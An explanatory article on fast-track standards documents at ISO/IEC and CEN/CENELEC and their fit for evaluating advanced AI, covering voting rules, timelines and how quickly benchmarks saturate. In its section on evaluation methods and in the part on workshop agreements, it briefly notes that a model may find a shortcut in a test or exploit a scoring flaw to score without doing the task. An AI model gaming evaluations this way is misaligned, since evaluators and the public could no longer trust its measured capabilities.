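# Fast-track standards documents for AI evaluation methods

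## Why would AI evaluation need something quicker than a full standard?

Fast-track standards documents are published specifications, reports and agreements that need fewer stages, or less agreement, than a full standard. Standards bodies offer them for subjects that move too quickly, or remain too unsettled, for the ordinary procedure. The evaluation of advanced AI is one such subject. Developers, government institutes and independent testers revise their methods within months, while a full international standard can take three years or more. The quicker documents include technical specifications, technical reports, publicly available specifications and workshop agreements, and some government agencies now publish drafts and guidance to similar ends. (Until October 2026 "fast-track" was also the name of one ISO procedure, for adopting a finished outside document as a full standard. ISO has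 since replaced it.)

### What a standard is and who writes it

The 2021 drafting rules in *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2* define a standard as a document of rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, approved by consensus by a recognised body. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are non-governmental organisations whose members are national standards bodies. They write AI standards together in a joint subcommittee called SC 42.

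National bodies nominate experts, who write the text in a working group that decides by consensus, without voting. The national bodies then comment and vote on the draft under the principle of "one country, one vote" (ISO, 2020, *My ISO job*). Countries that take an active part in a committee, called P-members, have a duty to vote, while O-members observe.

Consensus has a narrower meaning in these bodies than in ordinary speech. The procedural rulebook *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) defines it as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The process must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, but unanimity is not required. The committee's leadership judges whether consensus exists. If an important part of those concerned sustains an objection through minuted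 meetings, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it, but the work can continue without the objectors' agreement. They may then appeal.

A standard contains normative text, which sets out what its users must or should do, and informative text, which explains. A requirement uses "shall" and states a criterion that anyone claiming conformity must meet. A recommendation uses "should" and suggests a suitable course of action without ruling out others. In a standard for testing AI models, "the tester shall report the number of runs" would be a requirement, and "the tester should run each task at least ten times" would be a recommendation. A paragraph on why results vary between runs would be informative. A standard is not binding by itself, but a law or contract can make it binding by referring to it.

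Under ISO and IEC rules, every requirement in a standard must be objectively verifiable. Drafters may not write "sufficiently strong", and they may not specify a product's reliability unless a known test can check the claim in a reasonably short time. A committee that wants to require some level of safety from an AI model therefore first needs a way to measure it. Standards should also be based on the "consolidated results of science, technology and experience", and much of AI evaluation is not yet consolidated.

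### The six stages

The AI Standards Hub, a British information service, describes six broad stages in developing a standard that are common to all standards bodies, although the details differ between bodies. At ISO, the stages are proposal, preparatory, committee, enquiry, approval and publication.

A committee may first study an immature subject as a preliminary work item. The formal proposal then goes to a ballot. It passes if two-thirds of the P-members voting approve it and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, commit experts to the work. In the preparatory stage, those experts develop a working draft until they agree on it. In the committee stage, the national bodies comment on the draft, and the committee must respond to every comment. Further drafts circulate until the chair sees consensus. The chair can omit this stage if the experts already agree.

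At the enquiry stage the draft goes to all national bodies, including those outside the committee. It passes if two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. A draft that needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. Otherwise the national bodies normally vote again on a final draft, under the same thresholds, and from then on nobody may change its technical content. The central office has six weeks to publish.

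Several deadlines changed on 5 October 2026, when a single rulebook for ISO and IEC replaced their separate supplements. ISO (2026) announced the new rules in a circular on 1 May. The table compares the new rules with the ISO edition of ISO/IEC (2024).

| | 2024 rules | Rules from 5 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary item | up to 3 years | up to 24 months |
| Proposal ballot | 12 weeks, or 8 by committee resolution | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair so decides |
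| Comments on committee draft | 8 to 16 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Enquiry vote | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Final vote | 8 weeks (6 in IEC) | 6 weeks |
| Time limit | 18, 24 or 36 months to publication | 36 months to reach the approval stage |
| Extension | one, up to 9 months | one, up to 12 months |

Under the 2024 rules, a committee chose an 18, 24 or 36-month track when its project began. Each track reserved the last 12 months for the enquiry stage and everything after it, so a committee on the 18-month track had six months to produce a draft ready for a worldwide vote. A single limit has now replaced the tracks, and committees can no longer commit to 18 months. For a project that would have taken the 36-month track, the new limit looks slightly looser on paper, although ISO calls it stricter. The project now has to reach the approval stage by the deadline rather than be published by then,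 and the possible extension is three months longer.

Voting accounts for only part of the time. The 2026 comment and voting periods add up to 38 weeks at their default lengths, or 20 if a project takes every permitted shortcut. Standards Norway's training slides, *Opplæringstrinn II*, put the shortest path to a full standard under older rules at nine months. Secretariats and the central office are also allowed up to 54 weeks in total to compile comments, prepare texts and send them out. The rest of the three years goes on drafting and argument. A full standard can therefore be fairly quick when the experts agree before they start, but that is hard to arrange in AI evaluation, where experts still disagree about methods.

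Standards for test methods can also take longer than the time limit suggests. Before a committee settles on a method, it may want several laboratories to run it to see whether their results agree. ISO and IEC pause the project during this testing and do not count the time towards the limit.

A tighter timetable may have drawbacks too. In ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives* (2026), a long-time member of the ISO/IEC subcommittee on information security expects some standards to be less mature, and fears that a country could now kill an unwelcome project by stalling it until the deadline. The member admits this view is somewhat cynical, and the rules are too new for anyone to check it against experience.

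### What an evaluation method consists of

An evaluation method is the whole procedure that turns a question about a model into a result. Suppose a government institute wants to know whether a new model could break into a company's computer network without human help. Its engineers cannot test this on a real company, so they build simulated networks and choose tasks to represent that capability. That choice requires judgement, because a model might do well on small, untidy networks but badly on large, defended ones.

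The engineers then choose the model's instructions, its software tools, how much computing it may use, and whether the developer's safeguards are on or off. A poor harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, can make a capable model look harmless. When it scores the results, the institute may count only complete break-ins or give credit for partial progress. Somebody also has to read the records to see whether the model did the task or found a shortcut in the simulation.

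A model can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so the institute repeats the test. If the model succeeds in 10 runs out of 40, the estimated success rate p is 25%. The usual approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of runs, and in this case it stretches from about 12% to 38%. The formula assumes independent runs and covers only the play of chance on these particular tasks. It gives no information about how the model would fare on other networks. At the end the institute writes up the result, ideally with enough detail about the model version, tools and safeguards for another laboratory to repeat the work. Which success rate ought to worry anybody is a separate decision about risk.

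### How fast the tests wear out

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the strongest models. The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it issued a corrected set, "FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)", with 43 problems in the top tier. The corrections might explain some of the rise, but hardly all of it.

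All this took fourteen months, less than the shortest of ISO's old tracks. If a committee had started a standard based on Tier 4 in the month the test launched and kept to the 18-month schedule, the standard would have come out after the test had stopped being useful.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The ARC Prize Foundation released this set of unfamiliar, game-like environments in March 2026. The April revision of its paper "ARC-AGI-3" reports that humans can solve all of them and that the best frontier model at release scored 0.50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because it was measured with the foundation's Standard harness, which favours no developer. In "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" (September 2026), the foundation also published a score of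 99.9% for the same model on the same day, using a harness that included context-management features designed by OpenAI. A standard that specified the benchmark but not the harness would have allowed either score. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% took about six months, while the default voting periods for a full standard take nearly nine months.

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, ran into a different limit. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR published the current version of the measure, "Time Horizon 1.1", on 29 January 2026. By 8 May, METR was warning in "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already scored 16 hours or more. In a later post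 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR described its June figures as not robust.

Anthropic estimated in "When AI builds itself" (June 2026) that the time horizon doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double nine times during a 36-month project, a 512-fold increase. This extrapolation is too crude to be a forecast, but it gives an idea of how badly a task list chosen at the start of a project could fit the models on sale at the end.

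### Three speeds

The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency that itself writes standards, reported in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that traditional procedures often take 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication. It concluded that they cannot keep pace with agentic AI models, which carry out chains of actions on their own. That conclusion seems right for a standard that consists of a list of tasks, but it is much less clear for a standard about how to measure.

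Model capability changes with every release, sometimes within weeks. A test lasts until models saturate it or somebody finds it faulty, which took about a year for Tier 4. The principles of sound measurement barely change. Testers should decide what question they are asking before they choose the tasks, repeat their runs, give the uncertainty, describe the conditions and check the scoring. The interval formula above predates the computer. METR's trouble in 2026 was with its tasks, and the idea of expressing a result in human working time survived, as did the duty to say where the measurement stops being reliable.

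Principles alone do not lead two laboratories to the same result, so it would not be enough for a committee to spend three years putting them into a full standard. "The tester shall use an adequate harness" fails the verifiability rule for the same reason as "sufficiently strong", and a clause that named a specific harness would soon be out of date. Testers also need working knowledge that is more specific than the principles but outlasts any single benchmark, such as how many attempts to allow a model or how to detect cheating. This knowledge is too recent and too disputed for a full standard. A quicker document could be most useful for it, if it is published before practice changes.

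ISO and IEC encourage committees to publish intermediate documents, and they allow a committee that cannot agree on a full standard to issue a technical specification in the meantime. Comparing dates can partly show whether these documents, and their counterparts elsewhere, keep up with evaluation science. The losses from publishing faster are harder to measure and may include rounds of comment, national votes, a hearing for objectors and some legal standing.

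## How do the quicker documents of ISO and IEC work?

ISO and IEC publish four kinds of document that need fewer stages than a full standard: the Technical Specification (TS), the Publicly Available Specification (PAS), the Technical Report (TR) and the International Workshop Agreement (IWA). A committee such as SC 42 produces the first three alongside its full standards, while an IWA comes from an open workshop. Since 5 October 2026, all four have followed the common ISO/IEC rulebook, which overrides older guides where they differ.

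### What a committee skips

A TS, PAS or TR skips the enquiry stage, in which every national body can vote on a draft full standard. Only the committee's P-members vote on these documents, in an eight-week ballot. National bodies that are just observers on the committee, or do not belong to it, have no vote. A full standard fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it, but this rule does not apply to these ballots.

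Suppose 30 P-members respond to a ballot, but five abstain and three vote against without giving reasons. Those eight responses don't count, which leaves 22 votes. If 15 are in favour and 7 against, a TS passes, because it needs two-thirds. A full standard would fail on the same votes, because nearly a third are negative, unless at least six national bodies from outside the P-membership also voted for it. If the result is 12 to 10, the TS fails, but a PAS or a TR passes with the support of only 12 of the 30 members that responded, because each needs a simple majority.

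Votes this close should be unusual, because the experts who draft the text must first reach consensus among themselves. ISO now requires every project to belong to a working group, whose nominated experts act in a personal capacity rather than as delegates. Liaisons, which are outside organisations with a formal link to the committee, can also send people. A specialist who has not been nominated may attend up to two meetings as a guest. When a committee writes a TS, PAS or TR itself, the usual minimum of four or five P-members must supply experts. It can ask for an exception if it can show that only a few countries have the necessary knowledge, which may well be true of some kinds of frontier AI testing.

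The committee stage, when national bodies comment on the draft, is optional for all three documents. If the committee skips it, a national body with no expert in the working group may first see the text when it has to vote on it. That body can still send comments with its vote, but any technical change then requires another ballot, so the drafters have a reason to leave the text alone once it has passed.

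The rules allow committees to produce the quicker documents quickly but don't require it, because the 36-month limit for reaching the approval stage is the same as for a full standard. *ISO/IEC Directives Part1 2026年版の改訂ポイント* (濱岡, 2026), a briefing for the Japanese Standards Association, confirms that the limit covers TRs and that only full standards and their amendments can receive an extension. A committee could therefore spend nearly three years on a TS before voting on it.

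### Technical Specifications

A committee can plan a TS from the start if the subject is still developing. The proposal needs the same ballot as one for a full standard, and it may come from:

- a national body
- the committee's own secretariat, or another committee
- a "category A" liaison, which has the fullest formal link to the committee
- the technical management board, which oversees all technical work in ISO or IEC, or one of the board's advisory groups
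- the chief executive of ISO or IEC

A company or university laboratory is not on the list and has to persuade somebody who is.

The working group then drafts the text, and the P-members vote on it. This vote and the proposal ballot take 20 weeks together, or 16 with the shorter proposal ballot. A full standard takes 20 weeks of comment and voting if everybody already agrees, so a TS saves only about a month. It saves considerably more if the full standard would have needed every round, which takes 38 weeks. After a successful vote, the secretariat has up to 16 weeks to submit the text for publication.

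A TS may contain requirements. ISO and IEC also permit competing TSs with different technical solutions, as long as none conflicts with an existing full standard. This could suit AI evaluation, where one group of experts may want to give a model credit for partial progress on a task and another may want to count only complete successes. Each group could publish its method as a TS, and laboratories could find out which works better. But a developer could choose whichever method gives its model the higher score. A full standard is meant to provide one common solution worldwide, with options only where differences between markets justify them.

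A draft intended as a full standard can also become a TS if the experts disagree or the draft loses a vote. If it fails its enquiry vote, the chair can have a revised version put to the P-members as a draft TS, without returning to the earlier stages. The same option is available after a failed final vote. The management board can also instruct a secretariat to submit the latest available draft for publication as a TS. In the example above, the text fails as a full standard but might still be published as a TS, since a 15 to 7 vote is enough support for one.

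A committee may publish a TS because it chose a quicker route or because it lost a vote and fell back on one. After a lost vote, the text may have taken as long as a full standard. The cover is marked "TS" in both cases, so dates alone can give a misleading idea of how fast the procedure is.

ISO explains on its help page that a TS is meant for immediate use and for collecting feedback, and that the intention is for it to possibly become a full standard later. The committee doesn't have to convert it. If the committee wants to, two-thirds of the P-members voting must agree to start the work, and the text then goes through the ordinary stages, including the worldwide vote. The committee would at least start with a text that laboratories had tried.

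### Publicly Available Specifications

A PAS is meant for an urgent market need and may contain requirements. A committee can write one itself as a preliminary to a full standard if a simple majority of the P-members voting agree to start, at a meeting or by correspondence. The preparatory and committee stages are optional, so a group with a good draft can go almost directly to the vote.

The committee can also take over a document that an outside organisation has published. Because the chair alone can then start the ballot, this is the shortest route through an ISO or IEC committee. It takes eight weeks of voting, with no proposal ballot and no drafting. As with a TS, PASs on the same subject may compete, but none may conflict with an existing full standard.

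ISO's help page describes a PAS as similar to a TS but representing broader consensus. This is hard to reconcile with the 2026 rules, under which a TS needs two-thirds of the committee's votes and a PAS only a simple majority. "Broader consensus" may refer to agreement within the group that wrote the text.

A PAS also has a shorter life of at most six years, and the committee may set an earlier expiry date. ISO and IEC withdraw it automatically unless it becomes another type of document before then. The expiry date seems meant to compensate for the easier vote, although the rulebook does not give that reason.

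Until October 2026, a committee could also turn a draft that had failed its enquiry or approval ballot into a PAS. ISO has removed that option, according to its circular on the new rules. A failed draft of a full standard can still become a TS, but only with two-thirds of the votes, so a draft with only a bare majority can no longer be converted directly.

Committees already use the PAS for AI. A list of new work items (ISO, 2026) includes two PAS proposals on road vehicles, safety and artificial intelligence, both dated 10 February. One covers definitions and concepts, and the other covers "general requirements". Both belong to the committee on road vehicles, not to SC 42.

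### Technical Reports

A TR contains information only. The committee may publish one to report a survey of national bodies, describe work in other organisations or the state of the art, or explain the reasons for requirements in a related full standard. It may not include or imply requirements, recommendations or permissions.

A simple majority of the P-members voting starts the project. The working group prepares a draft, and another simple majority approves it for publication. If the members' comments lead to more than editorial changes, the second ballot lasts only four weeks.

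A TR cannot contain recommendations, which is both an advantage and a weakness for AI evaluation. A committee that cannot agree how many times to run a test could still agree on a description of what different laboratories do and why, because its members would not have to declare anyone's practice wrong. But a tester who wanted to know which practice to follow would find only an informed account of the choices.

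### International Workshop Agreements

Anyone can propose an IWA, including a company. An organisation that is neither a national body nor a liaison, or that is not international in scope, must first inform the national body in its country. The technical management board then decides whether to accept the proposal and looks for a national body to run the workshop's secretariat. If nobody volunteers, the central office may run it, as long as registration fees cover the costs.

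The organisers must announce the workshop at least 90 days in advance and send registered participants the programme and draft documents at least six weeks before it. Any organisation may register without being appointed by its national body. The organisers should seek a broad and balanced range of interests, and they can limit numbers, for instance to two people from each organisation. Participants from more than one country must attend.

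The participants write the text themselves. If they need more than one meeting, project teams work on it between meetings. There is no ballot. The proposer and the secretariat choose the workshop's chair, who decides whether the participants have reached consensus, using the same definition as the committees. The text then goes to publication without review or approval by any other body.

Anyone affected by the agreement can appeal within eight weeks of the workshop. They may argue that the workshop broke the procedure, that the text conflicts with existing or draft standards, or that it harms trade, safety, health or the environment. The management board decides the appeal. This gives outsiders some protection, but they have to notice the result in time and show one of these faults, whereas a national body can vote against a draft on any technical ground.

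The workshop rules do not exclude requirements. ISO and IEC must list the participating organisations and their countries in the document, so a reader can see, for example, whether anyone besides developers took part in a testing agreement. An IWA may compete with an existing ISO or IEC document, but it may not normally conflict with one. An IWA can last for at most six years. The organisation responsible for maintaining it must review it after three years, and can then confirm it for three more, withdraw it or submit it for conversion into a PAS, a TS or a full standard.

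### The four documents beside a full standard

In the table, "usual proposers" are those listed above for a TS.

| Document | Who may propose | Who drafts | Vote needed to publish | Stages skipped | May contain requirements | Review due | Longest life | Can become |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full standard | Usual proposers | Working group | All national bodies: two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, at most a quarter of all votes against | None, though the chair may omit the committee stage | Yes | Within 5 years | No limit | A new edition |
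| TS | Usual proposers | Working group | Two-thirds of P-members voting | Enquiry; committee stage optional | Yes | Within 5 years | No limit | Full standard |
| PAS | Committee decides, or chair for an outside text | Working group or outside organisation | Simple majority of P-members voting | Proposal ballot and enquiry; preparatory and committee stages optional | Yes | Before its expiry date | 6 years | Another type of document, including a full standard |
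| TR | Committee decides | Working group | Simple majority of P-members voting | Proposal ballot and enquiry; committee stage optional | No | Within 5 years | No limit | No set route |
| IWA | Anyone | Workshop participants | No ballot; chair judges consensus | All committee stages | Not excluded | After 3 years | 6 years | PAS, TS or full standard |

### Review, revision and expiry

Every new document has a stability date, and the committee expects the document to stay unchanged until the end of that year. For the first edition of a TS, a TR or a full standard, the date can be at most five years away. Before then, the committee must decide whether to confirm, change or withdraw the document. It can confirm a document any number of times, each time setting a new date up to 12 years ahead.

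A provisional document can therefore last a long time. If a committee published a TS in 2027 and always chose the latest permitted date, the first date would be in 2032 and, if the committee confirmed the TS that year, the next would be in 2044. A PAS published in 2027 would expire by 2033 at the latest. Forced expiry seems more suitable for a document about testing AI models. A committee can get much the same effect with a TS by choosing an early date, since it is supposed to consider how mature the subject is and what changes it can foresee. It may also bring the date forward later.

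Stability dates replace the old system of periodic "systematic reviews", but the new method applies only from 1 May 2027. According to 濱岡, reviews already under way continue, but no new systematic reviews begin after 5 October 2026. This means no routine reviews of ageing documents will start under either system for almost seven months, although a committee can still begin a revision whenever it thinks one is necessary.

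The rules limit small updates. A committee may issue a correction only for an accidental error or ambiguity, and the rules expressly exclude outdated information. It can publish a clarification within weeks, but only to explain the existing text. An amendment changes part of a document and leaves the rest closed to comment. A committee can amend a TS or a TR, but not a PAS, and a third amendment requires a new edition.

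For a TS, a full revision may be simpler. If the scope stays the same, the committee can start the revision with an ordinary decision, without a proposal ballot, and the revised text needs only the eight-week vote. A second edition could therefore appear faster than the first. If a document will need frequent changes, a committee can ask for a special maintenance agency or keep the standard as a database.

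### Adopting a text written elsewhere

The adoption process instead saves time by starting with a document that an outside organisation has already drafted and published. The committee puts this text directly to a worldwide enquiry vote, and if it passes, it becomes a full standard. National bodies still vote, but they lose most of their opportunity to shape the text.

In SC 42's parent committee, this process replaced both the old ISO fast-track procedure, whose use for Microsoft's OOXML document format caused a long dispute, and "PAS transposition". The latter name can be confusing, because transposition turned an outside specification into a full standard, whereas an outside text that a committee publishes as a PAS remains a PAS.

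A P-member, the committee's secretariat or a category A liaison may propose any published document if its original publisher consents. The committee holds a four-week ballot on whether to begin, and two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve. The chair then decides whether to open the 12-week enquiry, which uses the same approval thresholds as for any other full standard. The two ballots take 16 weeks in total, as long as the shortest route to a TS, but they produce a full standard, which has a higher status.

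An industry consortium can also submit its own documents once the committee has approved it as a Recognized Submitter. This approval requires another eight-week ballot and two-thirds majority. The status lasts two years at first. The consortium normally has six months to submit its first document, with a report on how the text meets the committee's criteria.

The text cannot change during the process. The chair decides, with the secretariat and the central office, whether any technical comments call for immediate changes. If none do and the text passes, it is published, and the committee keeps the comments for a future revision. If changes cannot wait, the adoption ends, and the document may then enter the ordinary procedure only if the form submitted with it allowed for that.

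An adopted text must respect the policies on patents, trade names, copyright and neutrality about who checks conformity, but the other drafting rules are only recommendations. These include the rule that requirements be verifiable, so an adopted standard might require "an adequate harness", which a committee could not do in its own draft.

Adoption suits a method that rarely changes. If the original publisher keeps control of the text, it must repeat the whole adoption process to revise the ISO version. If a consortium improved its testing protocol twice a year, the ISO version would probably be out of date much of the time. If the committee takes over maintenance instead, the consortium still owns its original, and the two texts could diverge.

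### One reporting protocol, four routes

Suppose several university laboratories and AI developers have drafted a protocol for reporting benchmark results. It requires anyone who publishes a score to give the model version, the harness, the number of runs, a 95% interval and whether the safeguards were on. The group wants developers to be able to cite the protocol.

To publish the protocol as a TS, the group persuades a national body to propose the project. Two-thirds of the P-members voting agree, and five of them nominate experts, some of whom may come from the original group. The working group rewrites each item in the protocol as a requirement using "shall", and objectors can insist on changes before the experts reach consensus. After the eight-week vote, a developer could claim that its report conforms to the TS, but not that it meets an International Standard. A customer could check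 the report against each requirement and find, for example, that it omits the number of runs. If a rival TS existed, the customer would also need to know which one the developer had chosen and why.

To make the protocol a **PAS**, the group would first publish it itself, and the committee's chair would then put the published text to a vote. Twelve votes to ten would be enough to approve it. The developer could make the same kind of claim as under the TS, and the requirements would be just as easy to check, but fewer countries might have supported them. After six years at most, the PAS would lapse or become another type of document, and a developer still citing it would be relying on a withdrawn document.

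To publish the protocol as a TR, the working group would have to remove every "shall" and "should". It would rewrite the protocol as an account of how laboratories report their results and what readers lose when laboratories omit the number of runs. A developer could then say that it had consulted the TR or used a practice described there, but it could not claim conformity, because the TR would contain no requirements. If the TR also described the practice of reporting a single lucky run, a developer that did this could cite the TR just as truthfully.

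To publish the protocol as an IWA, the group proposes a workshop, the management board accepts it, and the secretariat announces it 90 days ahead. Other developers, testers and perhaps some critics of benchmarks register, and the participants agree on the protocol after one or more meetings. If they keep the requirements, a developer could claim to follow the agreement reached by the organisations named in it. The value of that claim would depend heavily on who those organisations are. An IWA from forty organisations, including independent testers and large customers, would carry more weight than one from six developers, though the rules permit both.

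None of these routes includes a check on whether the developer's claim of conformity is true, and the claim would concern only the reporting. A developer whose model succeeded in a quarter of its runs could conform fully by publishing that rate with its interval and the other details, as could a developer whose model succeeded every time. Conformity would therefore not be evidence that a model was capable or safe.

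The group could use these routes in sequence. It could publish the protocol as an IWA, let laboratories use it for two or three years, and then propose a TS with the faulty clauses removed. If the method proved sound, the committee could later convert the TS into a full standard. A developer could then claim conformity with a text that every national body had been able to vote on.

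## Which quicker routes do European and national bodies offer?

European law recognises three regional standards bodies. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering, work through national members such as Germany's DIN and Spain's UNE. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, lets companies join directly. All three publish documents that need less agreement than a European Standard (EN), and some national bodies publish their own fast-track documents. These quicker documents differ mainly in who pays for the work, who may take part and who approves the text.

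An EN places heavy duties on the national members. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), a draft goes through a 12-week public enquiry with a vote, normally followed by an eight-week formal vote. The members must then adopt the EN as a national standard, usually within six months, and withdraw any conflicting national standard. While the work is under way, they must also suspend their own work on the subject (called standstill). The quicker documents do not normally bring these duties, which is probably why CEN and CENELEC can publish them with less agreement.

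### Workshop agreements

The CEN or CENELEC Workshop Agreement (CWA) is the European counterpart of the IWA. Named individuals and organisations, rather than countries, agree on it. *CEN and/or CENELEC Workshop Agreements* (CEN-CENELEC, 2024), the guide that governs the procedure, recommends a CWA for innovations that are not yet stable enough for an EN.

Any organisation, inside or outside Europe, can propose a CWA, but it needs a national member to run the secretariat. If it cannot find one, the CEN-CENELEC Management Centre calls for volunteers for 30 days. The proposer and the secretariat then draw up a project plan covering the background, objectives and details of the work. The secretariat must consult any technical committee that covers the subject, which for AI would probably be JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI. The committee has 30 days, or 45 in holiday periods,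 to report any conflict with a published EN or any other objection to the project. If it objects, CEN's technical board decides.

The management centre next posts the draft plan on its website for at least 30 days. Anyone may comment on it and attend the kick-off meeting, where those who want to continue approve the final plan. Attendees become participants only if they sign a registration form and let CEN and CENELEC exploit their contributions. Anyone who wants to join later also needs the workshop's agreement.

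The participants write the draft and comment on it. Any technical committee working in the same field receives the draft at the same time. CEN and CENELEC recommend a further 30 days of public comment but don't require them. A CWA can therefore be published when the public has seen only the plan for it.

The participants give their positions on the final draft, and the chair makes sure that they agree. There is no national vote at the end. CEN-CENELEC explained in its webinar slides *The revised Guide 29* (2024) that the 2024 revision removed the guide's provisions on voting because they gave the impression that workshops operate by vote. A workshop may still choose to vote. The published agreement lists the organisations that endorse it.

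If the committee's consultation and the public notice run one after the other, they take about 60 days, compared with at least 90 days' notice for an IWA. The remaining time depends on the participants, since CEN and CENELEC set no fixed drafting period. The laboratories and developers in the previous section already have a reporting protocol to use as a draft, so they could in principle finish within a few months.

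A CWA is valid for three years. The secretariat then consults the participants on whether to confirm, revise, convert or withdraw it. If a technical committee has taken over maintenance, the committee votes instead. A CWA can last at most six years from first publication, even if the workshop has revised the text. The technical board then decides on withdrawal.

A CWA may compete with another CWA but must not conflict with an EN. If CEN or CENELEC later publishes a conflicting EN, they must withdraw the CWA. If a group agreed a method for testing AI models in a CWA and JTC 21 settled on a different one, the CWA could be withdrawn, though the group would at least have had a published text to cite when arguing for its method.

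CEN and CENELEC also allow a CWA to take the form of computer code. This could be valuable for AI evaluation because results depend heavily on the harness. A workshop could publish the scoring program itself, so laboratories would not have to rebuild it from a description. Because a workshop is temporary, it would also have to decide who fixes the program when a flaw lets a model score well without doing the task.

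### The proposer's influence

Under the previous edition of the guide, CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CENELEC Workshop Agreements* (2020), the proposer and the secretariat agreed the financing, including any fees for participants, and the secretariat appointed the chair. The proposer had no formal veto over the text, but it had considerable influence before other participants joined, because it wrote the first version of the plan and the workshop had to respect the version adopted at the kick-off meeting.

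Suppose an AI developer pays for a workshop on benchmark reporting and omits independent checks of the results from its draft plan. A critic can object in writing or at the kick-off meeting. If the other participants approve the plan anyway, the critic can stay and work within its scope, or leave and have no part in approving the agreement. A participation fee might also discourage a small university group more than a large company.

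The proposer is often a publicly funded research project. A short procedure suits these projects because they have to deliver results before their funding ends. UNE took part in more than 110 European research and innovation projects between 2012 and 2023, and about 80% of its contributions to new or revised standards in them were CWAs. Several of these CWAs deal with test methods, including one for the accelerated ageing of ceramics for solar power plants and one for laboratory tests of a component for wave energy converters. They show that a workshop can agree on a test procedure. However, ceramics do not change every few months as AI models do, so these CWAs are weak evidence that a CWA could keep up with AI models.

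### The exclusion of safety

A CWA may not deal with safety. Until 2024, this ban applied only in CENELEC, and CEN allowed the subject if the workshop held a 60-day public comment period. CEN and CENELEC extended the ban because a CWA rests on less agreement than a standard, and they wanted solid agreement across Europe on health and safety. They also wanted to make it harder to use a CWA to get around a standard.

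The guide distinguishes safety from security, and a CWA may address security after a risk analysis. Safety means avoiding unacceptable risks of harm from accidents, foreseeable misuse or defective design. Security means preventing and reacting to natural or human-caused emergencies. The guide's examples of security include cybersecurity and protection against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

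AI evaluation does not fit this division neatly. A workshop on testing whether a model can break into computer networks could plausibly call its subject cybersecurity. A workshop on testing whether an AI agent deletes its user's files by mistake would concern safety, because it deals with accidents. Tests of whether a model's safeguards stop a user from planning a chemical attack seem to belong to both, because they concern foreseeable misuse as well as chemical threats. The technical committee could raise this during its consultation, and if it objected, the technical board would have to decide.

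The reporting protocol might fall outside the ban because it would only require developers to publish details such as the number of runs. It would be harder to justify as a CWA if it also set a score above which a model counted as safe.

### Technical Specifications and the national vote

A technical committee or similar body writes a CEN or CENELEC Technical Specification (TS). The work needs a commitment from at least five national members. The finished draft goes to all national members for 12 weeks of consultation and voting. The vote takes four weeks longer than at ISO and involves more of the membership.

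A draft TS passes at CEN if at least 55% of the votes cast are in favour and the countries in favour have at least 65% of the combined population of all the countries that voted. Abstentions do not count. If 20 members vote, from countries with 400 million people in total, the supporters need 11 votes and must represent at least 260 million people. Three large countries with 150 million people between them could therefore block a TS that the other 17 supported. If the draft fails either condition, CEN separately counts the votes of a core group called Blue-type Members, and the draft passes if it meets both conditions there. CENELEC requires a simple majority and 71% of weighted votes.

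Six developers could publish a CWA on their own if no other organisation registered for the workshop. To publish a TS, they would need enough national members to vote for it, and each member could consult its own country's universities, regulators and consumer groups before voting.

A TS may save less time than expected, because an EN can also need only one 12-week vote. If the EN passes its enquiry vote and the committee accepts no technical changes, the committee can skip the formal vote. A TS is most useful when people still disagree. Members can keep conflicting national standards, one official language is enough, and standstill does not apply unless the technical board decides otherwise.

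As at ISO, a committee can fall back on a TS when a draft EN lacks support, and it may publish alternative test methods as competing TSs. It must review a TS within three years and try to convert it into an EN. It must give a valid reason to keep it as a TS for another three years. ISO allows up to five years before the first decision, so European committees are under more pressure to deal with outdated methods.

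A European Technical Report (TR) needs a simple majority for approval, as at ISO. The vote lasts 12 weeks, although the technical board can shorten it. CEN and CENELEC set no limit on the life of a TR but recommend regular reviews.

### The European Agile Specification

CEN-CENELEC (2026) announced on 6 November that they had approved a new type of document, the European Agile Specification (EAS). They had tested it in selected committees during a pilot phase that was due to last until October, according to KAN's *Pilot phase for European Agile Specifications*. KAN is a German commission in which employers, employees, public authorities and accident insurers discuss workplace safety standards. Its critical position paper from March, *Accelerated standardisation processes at CEN/CENELEC* (2026), described the planned procedure, but CEN and CENELEC may have changed some details before they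 approved it.

Under that plan, the technical committee votes for four weeks on whether to take up a subject. The working group may start drafting before this vote, and a smaller team within it can prepare the first version. Nobody has to choose the type of document at the start. Once the working group supports the draft, the group can decide to publish it as an EAS, and the committee votes on it for another four weeks. If the vote fails, the draft goes back to the group. The two votes take eight weeks in total, less than the single vote on a CEN TS.

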